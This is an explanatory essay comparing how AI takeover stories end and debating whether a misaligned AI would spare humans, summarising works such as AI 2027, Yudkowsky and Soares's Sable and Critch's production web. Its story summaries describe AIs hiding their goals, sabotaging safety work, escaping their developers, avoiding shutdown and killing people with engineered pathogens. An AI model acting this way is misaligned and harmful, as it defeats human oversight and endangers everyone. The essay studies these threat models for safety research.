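# Extinction or permanent disempowerment: how AI takeover stories end, and whether an AI would spare humans

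## Three endings and the terms needed to compare them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, pursuing goals that their developers never intended, gain effectively all power over the future of Earth's civilization. AI safety researchers, philosophers and fiction writers disagree about how such an event would end. In some accounts every human dies, while in others people survive without power, either as a remnant or in comfort. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI that shares almost none of humanity's values would still choose to spare humans, given that sparing them might take almost none of its resources.

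The three endings are easier to compare if they all follow the same takeover. Suppose AI systems run most of the world's laboratories, factories, power grids and military logistics. Over a few months they stop obeying the people nominally in charge, and no government can dislodge them.

One ending is extinction, in which no human is left alive and the AIs decide everything. They may have released a pathogen, or kept building until the planet was too hot to live on. Another is permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but can never again decide their own future. There may be billions of them, or fifty thousand in a sealed habitat, eating what the AIs supply and living where the AIs allow. The last is comfortable disempowerment, a form of permanent disempowerment in which people are materially well off. For example, eight billion people might be alive, most of them richer and healthier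 than anyone today. They might hold elections to decide school curricula and street names, but the AIs would decide what happens to the oceans, the Moon and the other stars.

"Permanent" in these definitions means that humanity cannot recover. The standard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which classes a brutal world regime that collapses after a decade as terrible but "endurable", because humanity could recover from it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compares a disempowered humanity to chimpanzees, who have no say in their species' future because a more intelligent species holds the power.

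### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is one whose goals go against what its developers intended. Even a chatbot that flatters its users can count as misaligned, but only severe misalignment leads to takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, defines such a takeover narrowly in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The AIs must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, not be controlled by any other group of humans, and seize effectively all power held by civilizations originating on Earth. This excludes a coup in which a general directs the AIs and ends up ruling the world. It also excludes a world in which humans sell their power to AIs through deals that the AIs largely honor.

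In Christiano (2023), *What's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines takeover more loosely, as any outcome in which AI systems govern the world and humans failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. This definition doesn't require AI to seize power, so it leaves room for gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence through many ordinary steps as they hand over jobs, budgets and decisions. Ord lists gradual disempowerment as a separate threat from seizure, but either route could lead to any of the three endings.

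### Who counts as alive

"Extinction" needs a definition because an AI with complete control over matter could change people drastically without killing them. Greenblatt's definition is the most explicit in the debate. He counts people as dead if an AI modifies them without informed consent in a way that they would consider about as bad as death or that makes them extremely different people. He also counts unwanted uploading, the creation of a working digital copy of a person's brain, as death. For him, extinction means that every human in this universe is dead in this extended sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

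This leads to some odd results. If an AI rewired every brain on Earth to make people adore it, eight billion people would still eat, talk and go to work. Yet Greenblatt would call this extinction if the rewiring went deep enough. He would say that humanity had survived if everyone accepted an informed offer to become an upload, even if no biological human remained.

His test for uploads is whether the person would be fine with being uploaded on reflection. Someone who never agreed may still count as alive, and someone who hates what happens to them after uploading counts as dead. The test is reasonable but hard to apply here, because the AI that made the copy would also control the conditions in which the copy reflects. The test also assumes that an upload can be the same person as the original. In 2002, Bostrom described a successful upload as one that preserves the original mind's memories,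 skills, values and consciousness. Anyone who thinks an upload is only a copy will say that uploading kills everyone who undergoes it, even those who consent.

Stored brain scans are even harder to classify. An AI might scan every brain before dismantling the planet, then store the scans. Greenblatt's wording covers digitizing and emulating a brain, but in this case nobody runs the emulation. If the AI later runs the scans and the people are content, the gap resembles a long sleep. If it never does, the archive is hard to distinguish from a detailed record of dead people. People in this debate have not agreed on whether stored scans count as survival, so a claim that "humans survive" means little unless the writer specifies this. Greenblatt does say that humans an AI might simulate later, who do not really descend from anyone living now, have no bearing on whether humanity went extinct.

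If an AI kills almost everyone but keeps 5,000 people in a reserve, more than 99.9999 percent of humanity has died but the species is not extinct. Some estimates refer to the share of people who die, and others to whether the species survives. When readers pressed Christiano on his figure for "most humans" dying, he said he meant more than half. One of those readers raised a variant in which the AI leaves a group too small to sustain itself and the species ends when its last members die of old age, which counts as extinction under a 300-year limit.

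The same limit counts it as extinction when a last generation lives out its natural life in peace but has no children because of the AIs, since the last of them would die within about a century. Greenblatt makes an exception where people make an informed decision to die out although they could have continued. An AI that never harms anyone and merely lets humanity dwindle falls between these two cases. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would shrink to about eight million after ten generations of 30 years. Three centuries would have passed without extinction, even if the decline then continued to zero. Any time limit creates borderline cases like this, but this one at least keeps forecasters from attributing whatever happens in ten thousand years to the takeover.

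### Catastrophes in which nobody dies

Much of the writing on takeover uses the vocabulary of existential risk, which covers more than extinction, though many readers take it to mean only that. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord, as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction.

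Bostrom and Ord both list catastrophes that leave survivors. Of the four classes in Bostrom's 2013 paper, only one is extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches mature technology. In flawed realization, it does, but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the possible value. In subsequent ruination, a good start later goes permanently wrong. His example of a future that nearly everyone would call flawed is a small population scraping by in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities lie unused, which is close to the reserve described above. Ord sorts catastrophes by the kind of world they lock in, which can be one without humans, one without civilization, or one with an intact but terrible civilization.

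Bostrom's 2002 paper describes two different endings with the same cause, a badly programmed superintelligence. In one of his "bangs", sudden disasters that end intelligent life, the machine's goals lead it to annihilate humankind. In one of his "shrieks", futures that achieve only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable, the machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals.

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. The idea is needed to explain why a future in which no one is killed could be comparable to extinction. Bostrom estimates how many lives are possible, starting with Earth alone. A billion people living sustainably for a billion years makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. His lower bound for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10^34 years of life, or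 10^32 such lives. If most future minds run on computers, his lower bound rises to 10^52 lives.

Under comfortable disempowerment, humans might keep a pleasant Earth for a billion years while AIs take everything else. Humanity would then keep one part in 10^16 of its potential on the biological estimate, and one part in 10^36 on the computational one. That is a drastic loss, provided that what the AIs do with their share is worth little. The figures rest on large assumptions about space travel and digital minds, and they measure value by adding up lives, which many moral theories reject. Whether people alive today should care about this loss as much as their own deaths is a separate dispute.

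The definitions can also fail to count human extinction as an existential catastrophe. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life originating on Earth, and Ord includes any new moral agents to which humans give rise. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a reason for such breadth in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If humans or relevantly similar successors flourished on other planets after Earth became uninhabitable, Earth's emptiness would not be an existential catastrophe. But AIs are also intelligent and come from Earth, so on the broad reading the death of every human is a catastrophe only if the remaining AIs fail to realize most of what was worth having. Bostrom's example of such a failure is a wealthy civilization of machines that lack consciousness, with nobody there to enjoy the wealth.

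"Doom", the most common word in online arguments, has no fixed meaning. Vladimir Nesov points out in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025) that strong permanent disempowerment counts as an existential risk under Bostrom's definition, although many people would not call it doom. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give very different probabilities of doom.

### Two assumptions behind the debate

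Nearly everyone in the argument accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence does not fix goals. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end, and greater skill does not by itself produce a nobler end. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne write in *AI Safety* that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve "any kind of goal". A common reply is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely understand that its makers did not want this. Ord agrees, but argues that understanding the mismatch gives the machine a reason to hide it, and that researchers do not yet know how to build a system that would instead change its own goals to match ours. The thesis is only about what is possible. Whether the AIs companies actually train will have strange goals depends on the training.

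The other shared assumption, called instrumental convergence, is that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. In a book extract published by Nautilus, Ord considers an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible. It has a reason to avoid being switched off and to stop humans from rewriting its goals, because either would leave it with less of what it now counts as reward. Extra computers, materials and human helpers would let it shape the world to produce more reward. Because humans would interfere with all of this, it also has a reason to take control from them and to conceal its plan until it is too late for them to resist. These reasons don't depend on fear or malice. In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

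The argument is strongest for an agent with a single goal that can always be pursued further. An agent has much less reason to try to take the whole solar system if its goal is modest or short-term, or if it has several goals that limit one another.

The two assumptions make it easy to imagine an AI that is indifferent to people, meaning that it gives human survival no weight, for or against. If such AIs held all the power and nothing outside them rewarded sparing people, Greenblatt expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, the very fast growth of factories, energy use and spacecraft. But if almost any goal can accompany great intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis holds, then so can slight caring, a tiny positive weight on human survival, perhaps enough for the AI to devote a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to keeping people alive. Participants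 call this "pseudokindness". Instrumental convergence does not rule it out either. It gives the AI a reason to want the matter and energy that humans use, but it does not show that gaining so small a share would outweigh even a slight preference for leaving them alive.

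## How published takeover stories end

The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence don't determine whether an AI in power would leave people alive, so the writer of a takeover story has to decide. Most recent stories are mainly meant to show how AIs could gain power, and they cover the fate of the humans in a few sentences at the end. Readers can ask whether each ending follows from the plot or could be replaced without changing anything before it.

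Four well-known stories end with everyone dead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story, with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and everyone dies in the race ending. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, tell the story of a fictional AI called Sable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of his "production web" story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

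In other stories people survive, at least for a while. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) leaves a few survivors in confinement. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow loss of control followed by a sudden one. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots look after people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, predicts that machines will keep humans as domestic animals.

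| Story | Fate of the humans | How it comes about | Reason for killing or keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Dead, with brain scans in storage | AIs win trust, build a robot economy, then release bioweapons | People are in the way of further building |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Dead | An escaped AI spreads a disease, and people turn to AI for the cure | The AI needs people only until machines can replace them |
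| Critch's production web (2021) | Dead | Automated companies use up land, water and oxygen | Nobody decides to kill them, and production no longer needs them |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) | Dead | A model escapes from its training run and spreads across the internet | The goal it adopts has no place for them |
| Clymer (2025) | A few survivors in managed environments | An engineered war, then engineered pathogens | The survivors can no longer threaten the AI's control |
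| *What failure looks like* (2019) | Alive without influence, then a catastrophe with no stated death toll | Society pursues what it can measure, and AI systems that seek influence later break down together | Nobody chooses their fate |
| *With Folded Hands* (1947) | Alive, safe and forbidden almost everything | Protective robots spread from planet to planet | The robots' directive is to guard people from harm |
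| *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) | Domestic animals, better off than before | Machines evolve faster than people | Machines need people to build and repair them |

### Everyone dies

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each generation of its AI to build the next. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's training rewards success at tasks and honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the company cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing to do research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding being shut down. Kokotajlo and colleagues put its concern for human preferences at roughly zero and compare it to most people's concern for the preferences of insects.

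Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it. In the slowdown branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the company later shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent successors. In the race branch, it votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

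Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. It advises officials, manages the economic transition and persuades the US military to accept autonomous weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People believe Consensus-1 is meant to help both countries flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

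At this point people are disempowered but comfortable. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people without real work receive a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, but people trust the AIs more with each quiet week. Kokotajlo and colleagues place humanity's last plausible chance to control its future in December 2027, two and a half years before the killing. If the scenario stopped at the end of 2029, it would be among the mildest in the table.

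The robot economy keeps growing. By the end of 2028 its factories are making a million new robots a month, and it would double in about a year even without trade. By early 2030 it has filled its special economic zones and much of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build where people live. It builds around them for about three months. Then it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors, including sailors on submarines and people in bunkers.

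In *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies, possibly to revive them one day. According to a footnote, "arguably" only a few people actually died, so whether this ending is extinction depends on whether stored scans count as survival. The scenario ends in the 2030s with the scans still in storage and leaves open whether anyone is ever revived.

The other human remnant is a population of bioengineered creatures, which by 2035 differ from humans as corgis differ from wolves. They sit in rooms like offices, look at readouts of Agent-4's research and excitedly approve of it, because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. So Agent-4 wants something like people around, but this doesn't save anyone, because it can design creatures that suit it better. Soares argues more generally in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a capable enough AI would take a trading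 partner apart once it could rearrange the atoms into a better one.

*AI 2027* traces over several years how people come to hand over control, so the takeover follows from its plot. The story gives much less support for the killing. Consensus-1 kills people because they have become too much of an impediment to building, not in self-defense, since by 2030 nobody could resist it. Yet *AI 2027* explains in another footnote that the AIs expand into space for resources, and that if Earth were special to Agent-4, it could be preserved while the AIs mined Mercury and the asteroids. Only the AIs' indifference rules this out. If they cared even slightly, the same plot could end with people still living as they did in 2029, or in a reserve.

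In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls the biological attack "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario makes it. He argues that a world with such advanced technology would also have advanced defenses, but *AI 2027* gives the new powers to only one side. He grants that some of the defenses he proposes would be unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world. His objection is strongest if some people still have AIs that work for them. In the race ending, nobody does by 2030, because Consensus-1 has replaced the leading systems of both superpowers.

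*AI 2027* says that it was written one period at a time until it reached an end, then scrapped and started again, without aiming for any particular ending. It says the race ending came first because it seemed most plausible. The slowdown branch was added to show how humans might stay in control, and *AI 2027* warns that it isn't a recommendation. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people also shaped the scenario. This is good evidence that extinction wasn't chosen for dramatic effect. It is weaker evidence that extinction is the right last step, since that depends on Agent-4's goals, and *AI 2027* says there is no consensus about what goals such systems would have.

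Later comments have mostly been about the slowdown branch and the dates. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called the slowdown a "terrifying path" that nobody should aim for. The writers have since published slower forecasts. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they now expect AIs to code autonomously in the early 2030s, put superintelligence at 2034, and give no date for humanity's destruction.

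Yudkowsky and Soares give their AI, Sable, a more pressing reason to keep people alive for a time. Sable escapes from Galvanic, the company that built it, while the company is using it to work on hard mathematical problems. It spreads copies of itself and gains money and influence, but it still needs people to run the power stations and factories, so it makes a virus that causes cancer. The disease kills many people, and robots take over their jobs. The survivors, desperate for treatments, give AI more computing power to find them. Once Sable is far more intelligent and no longer needs human labor, it uses the planet's resources for its own purposes, and the remaining people die.

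Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's story as an illustration and don't claim that events will take this course. They compare the situation to a chess game against a much stronger player, where an onlooker can predict who will win but not the moves. Their case for the ending is in the other chapters of their book, where they argue that an AI with alien goals would have no use for people. A reader who rejects that argument could accept every step of the story up to Sable's final rise and still imagine it ending with humans kept in a reserve.

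In Gwern's story, the ending follows from the AI's goal. An experimental model has read a lot of internet text, including the famous thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It considers that it might be that AI, which people online call Clippy after Microsoft's old office assistant. If it were, taking over the world would bring it enormous reward, so it acts accordingly. It breaks out onto the internet, copies itself and grows too fast for anyone to respond. The narrator mocks the idea that such a program really thinks or plans, then adds in parentheses that the deaths are real. Gwern focuses on the speed of the takeover and ties each stage to published machine learning research. He doesn't need to explain the deaths further, because a paperclip maximizer by definition has a use for every atom.

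### Extinction without a killer

In the production web story, nobody decides to kill anyone. It begins with software that advises managers on running a company. The advice is so good that managers can hand over their jobs, and companies that refuse to automate fall behind. Over time the automated companies in mining, construction and utilities trade mostly with each other, until they need nothing from outside. They replace their workers with machines, pay the workers generously to retire, and sell goods to everyone at very low prices. Regulators lose track when the companies switch to digital currencies. Lawsuits also fail, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well.

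In Critch's story, people realize too late that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. The companies no longer gain anything by pleasing people, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Arable land, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, gradually run out.

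Critch tells the story four times. In the second version, companies automate engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the stricter ones give in or lose importance. The fourth takes about two years and begins with automated organizations that trade a new digital currency. By the end of the first year, one of them is building 100,000 free houses a day, and homeowners who might object receive cars and yachts. In the second year, three of these organizations cover the planet with factories that build more factories, each producing five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become over 200 million within twelve days if materials held out.

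Critch deliberately ends all four versions with the same sentence about resources running out. He argues that competitive pressure to produce leads to the same result whoever automates first. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. The repetition supports his claim that many routes lead to a loss of control, but not his claim about what happens afterwards. None of the versions explains why production would continue until the oxygen was gone, or why no company would set aside a little land for people.

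Christiano, replying to Critch, objected that these companies fail even their own shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. He considered an AI manager misaligned if it satisfies its board at every meeting while leading the board members to their deaths, so he saw the story as ordinary misalignment in many firms at once. Critch answered that each board might approve of its AI's decisions given what competitors are doing, and still wish that everyone would stop. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that powerful governments regulate companies and invade countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. He argued that if their AI advisers were honest, leaders would know what was coming in time to stop it. A reader who admired the story objected in a comment under Critch's post that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers might push back.

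In 2024 Critch explained that he works on AI for healthcare partly because he still fears that an economy run by machines will gradually stop supporting human life. His 2021 post also includes two versions of a "flash war". In one, automated systems retaliate after a false alarm. In the other, a faulty system misinforms the people who decide whether to retaliate. Both are extinction stories without a takeover, because everyone dies and no AI ends up in power.

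### A few survivors

In Clymer's story, an AI called U3 reaches superintelligence and secretly gains control of its creators' computers. It sabotages their safety measures and spreads copies of itself around the world, including to rival countries. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases fast-spreading biological weapons. Some of these are "mirror-life" pathogens, which are built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Human collaborators have helped U3 prepare hidden industrial bases, which it uses to outproduce what remains of the world's governments. U3 confines the few people left to environments it manages.

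Consensus-1 already holds all the power when it uses biological weapons to clear land. U3 needs them earlier, to defeat its opponents, so most people die in the struggle for power. U3 could therefore kill most of humanity even if it mildly preferred to keep people alive, as long as it wanted to win more. The story is thus little evidence of how U3 would have treated billions of people who posed no threat.

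Clymer's story, like *AI 2027*, could have ended differently. An AI that can round up the survivors of a global collapse could also kill them. Confining them would make sense if U3 valued people slightly, was curious about them or expected some use for them, but an indifferent AI that wanted the land would have no reason to keep them alive. The two stories are similar up to that point, with secret sabotage, weapons buildups and engineered disease. Whether the last few people live depends on what the AI wants once it has won, and the takeover itself is little evidence of that.

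### Comfort and slow loss

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a gradual failure, rather than the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that people can measure, but many things that matter are hard to measure. It is easier to raise the number of people who say they feel well informed than to make them well informed, and easier to lower reported crime than actual crime. Companies and governments that pursue the measurable goals get good results at first. Over time, the measures drift further from what people care about, and AI systems become so persuasive that people can no longer reason their way past them. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but there is never one moment when everyone agrees that it has.

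The second part is more violent. Training can produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them gain it. Christiano compares this to the "greedy" patterns that emerge in economies and ecosystems. Eventually such systems run so much of society that people couldn't recover if many of them failed at once. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster leads a few to stop behaving as intended, others follow, and people permanently lose control. Christiano gives no death toll, and his loose definition of takeover doesn't require any deaths.

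In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why the loss of power can't be undone. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get things done, and the AIs could easily stop them from taking the work back. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would also oppose the change, though most of them would be AIs. People have therefore lost power for good once they have delegated enough, but whether they survive is a separate question. Critch's story starts from similar conditions and ends with everyone dead, mainly because he assumes that the automated companies eventually stop supplying people.

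In Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, robots take caring for people to an extreme. Underhill sells household robots in an American town. A new kind, called humanoids, arrives from another planet with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over all the work and forbid anything that might cause injury. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. He is secretly building a weapon to destroy the distant machine that controls them, but the weapon fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up contented, with no memory of what he tried to do. Underhill tells them he is happy too, because he fears the same operation.

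In this story, the robots' goal determines humanity's fate. The humanoids will keep people safe however many resources that takes. They still count as misaligned, because Sledge wanted to protect people and never intended to take away their freedom. Williamson later connected the story to the atomic bomb and to the fear that well-intentioned inventions could have disastrous long-term results. He went on to write a novel about the same robots, *The Humanoids* (1949).

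Butler also expects the machines to treat people kindly, but his reason is that they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. In his letter, he argues that machines are evolving, with humans doing the selecting, and will one day be to us what we are to horses and dogs. He thinks people would probably be better off tame than wild. Yet he ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.

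Butler's reason for expecting kindness disappears once machines can build and repair each other, as they do in *AI 2027* and in the production web. Humans might then be in the position of horses. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that many horses remain because people like them. Human survival would likewise depend on the machines liking humans, and indifferent machines would have no such reason to keep them alive. Butler didn't hold to his prediction for long. In an 1865 article he treated machines as extensions of the human body, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he imagined a country that had destroyed most of its machines for fear of their evolution.

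The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) compares twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI, including endings like these. In "conquerors", AIs get rid of humanity by a method people don't understand. In "zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and are unhappy about it. In "benevolent dictator", an AI runs society under strict rules that most people accept, while in "protector god" it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. For each outcome, Tegmark asks whether humans exist, are in control, are safe and are happy, and he invites readers to decide which outcome they would want. His "descendants" outcome is the hardest to place among the three endings, because AIs replace humanity but people leave gracefully and regard the AIs as worthy children. Greenblatt's exception for an informed choice to die out might apply to it.

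## The case that a takeover kills everyone

Most of the stories that end in extinction involve an indifferent AI. Nate Soares argues that such an AI would kill everyone even though it has no reason to go out of its way to do so. He makes this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post that partly responds to *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) by the researcher Katja Grace.

After readers objected that an AI might care about people a little, he added a sentence at the top of the post to explain that his claim concerns only an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity and to sentient life in general. He agreed that this claim alone doesn't show that AI will probably kill everyone. That conclusion also requires showing that AIs will be indifferent, which he believes but argues for elsewhere. Many of the best objections to the individual steps of his argument are in the comments under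 the post, where Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman replied at length.

### What an indifferent AI would gain

Soares first argues that an AI could burn plants, animals and people as fuel to do whatever it was going to do slightly faster. He recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square meter of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. A small head start could matter to an AI that wanted to expand through space, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

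Soares gives two reasons why an AI wouldn't just mine asteroids and ignore Earth, even though the rest of the solar system holds far more energy. First, the AI would probably want the Sun, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze even if the AI never attacked anyone. Second, the AI could use both the Sun and the biosphere, and it would harvest the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it took.

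Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although hardly anyone hates them and many people try to protect them. Other people want land and wood, and they can take the forest without giving up the land they already have.

The gain from the biosphere is extremely small, however. By Soares's own figure, burning all of it would release about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which the Sun emits in less than a thousandth of a second. Christiano called the gain a rounding error and thought people were much more likely to die because AIs building industry as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate. A truly indifferent AI would still have a reason to take even this small gain, so Soares's conclusion follows.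 But a small reason to spare humans could outweigh it, which is why so much of the debate is about how much an AI would lose by sparing them.

Another commenter doubted that the AI would bother to kill everyone, arguing that people don't trade with ants but don't exterminate them either, because it isn't worth the effort. An AI would have a limited number of machines at any time, and it might do better to take Mercury apart than to burn the biosphere in Antarctica. Someone replied that a capable AI would try to fix a shortage of machines early on by building more. The commenter accepted that an indifferent AI would very likely dismantle the Sun eventually, though perhaps not for decades or centuries. If it took more than 300 years, humanity might last several more generations, and Greenblatt's definition would not count the result as extinction caused by the takeover.

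### Humans could build a rival

Soares gives a reason that doesn't depend on energy. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could challenge the first even if humanity might not be able to. The AI could guard against this by monitoring everyone, or by making its infrastructure strong enough to withstand any rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier, especially since some would work hard to evade the monitoring.

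Shulman replied that monitoring people would take few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and the guards could also run the place where people lived. He estimated that this would take little energy compared with what human bodies already use. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested that the AI could simply take away the specialized chips that AI systems run on.

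A harsher option would be to destroy all human technology. One commenter pointed out that eight billion people without it would not build a superintelligence any time soon. But most people depend on global supply chains to stay alive, so this might also kill most of them.

These replies are strong if the AI has already won. It could then keep people from building a rival with almost no effort, so the threat of one gives it very little extra reason to kill them. The threat is more serious early on, when the AI can't yet watch everyone or seize every chip. Killing people at that stage would be part of the struggle for power, as it is in Clymer's story.

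### The billionaire and the $77

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by Yudkowsky at MIRI in 2024, disputes the claim by some supporters of rapid AI development that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so an AI that enclosed the Sun but left a gap for Earth would give up only that share of the sunlight it could collect. Yudkowsky argued that so small a loss is still not reason enough to expect an AI to accept it. He compared it with $77 to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. That is about the same share of his fortune, but Arnault won't send someone $77 just because they ask for it.

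The comparison is meant to show that wealth makes a gift affordable without giving anyone a reason to make it. Yudkowsky also argued that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for eight billion people, and much more sunlight than that falls on Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could therefore do it without a large solar system, while one that didn't would gain a little energy by taking Earth's sunlight, however large the solar system was.

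Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by pointing out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so someone who guessed that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky replied that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. Even if Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would make about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible things to buy than that, so any particular one would probably miss out.

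Another commenter pointed out that people would only be asking to keep what they already have. This is a better objection, because many people who would refuse to give a stranger $77 would also refuse to steal $77 from a stranger. But the objection works only if the AI makes the same distinction, and an AI that was reluctant to take things from people would not be indifferent to them. The analogy defeats the argument from the size of the solar system, but it can't predict what an actual AI would do, because it assumes that the AI has no wish to help. Several commenters wanted Yudkowsky to answer Christiano's argument that an AI might care a little. Others defended him, saying he had set out to refute only one bad argument.

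### Why trade would not protect people

If an AI won't give people sunlight, they might try to buy it. Comparative advantage, a principle from economics, seems to suggest that they could, because two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its lead is larger in buns, so it gains by making more buns and leaving some hot dogs to Sylvania.

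In this example, both countries survive whether or not they trade, and neither can take the other's land. Without those assumptions, the gains from trade don't guarantee anyone's survival. Suppose a machine can do an hour of human work for 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity. A person who works ten hours a day saves the AI 10 kilowatt-hours, so it would never pay more than that for a day's work. Suppose also that the land that feeds and houses this person would generate 50 kilowatt-hours a day if covered with solar panels. The AI would gain 50 kilowatt-hours a day by taking the land, but at most 10 by leaving the person there and buying their labor. A person who had to rent the land would owe 50 kilowatt-hours a day and earn at most 10.

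Comparative advantage still holds in this case. As long as the person is alive, it makes sense to give them the work in which the machine's lead is smallest. But it doesn't follow that their work is worth the resources needed to keep them alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the principle determines who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid. Yudkowsky applies this to the horses that cars replaced, whose work was no longer always worth their hay. He adds that Europeans did not always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land.

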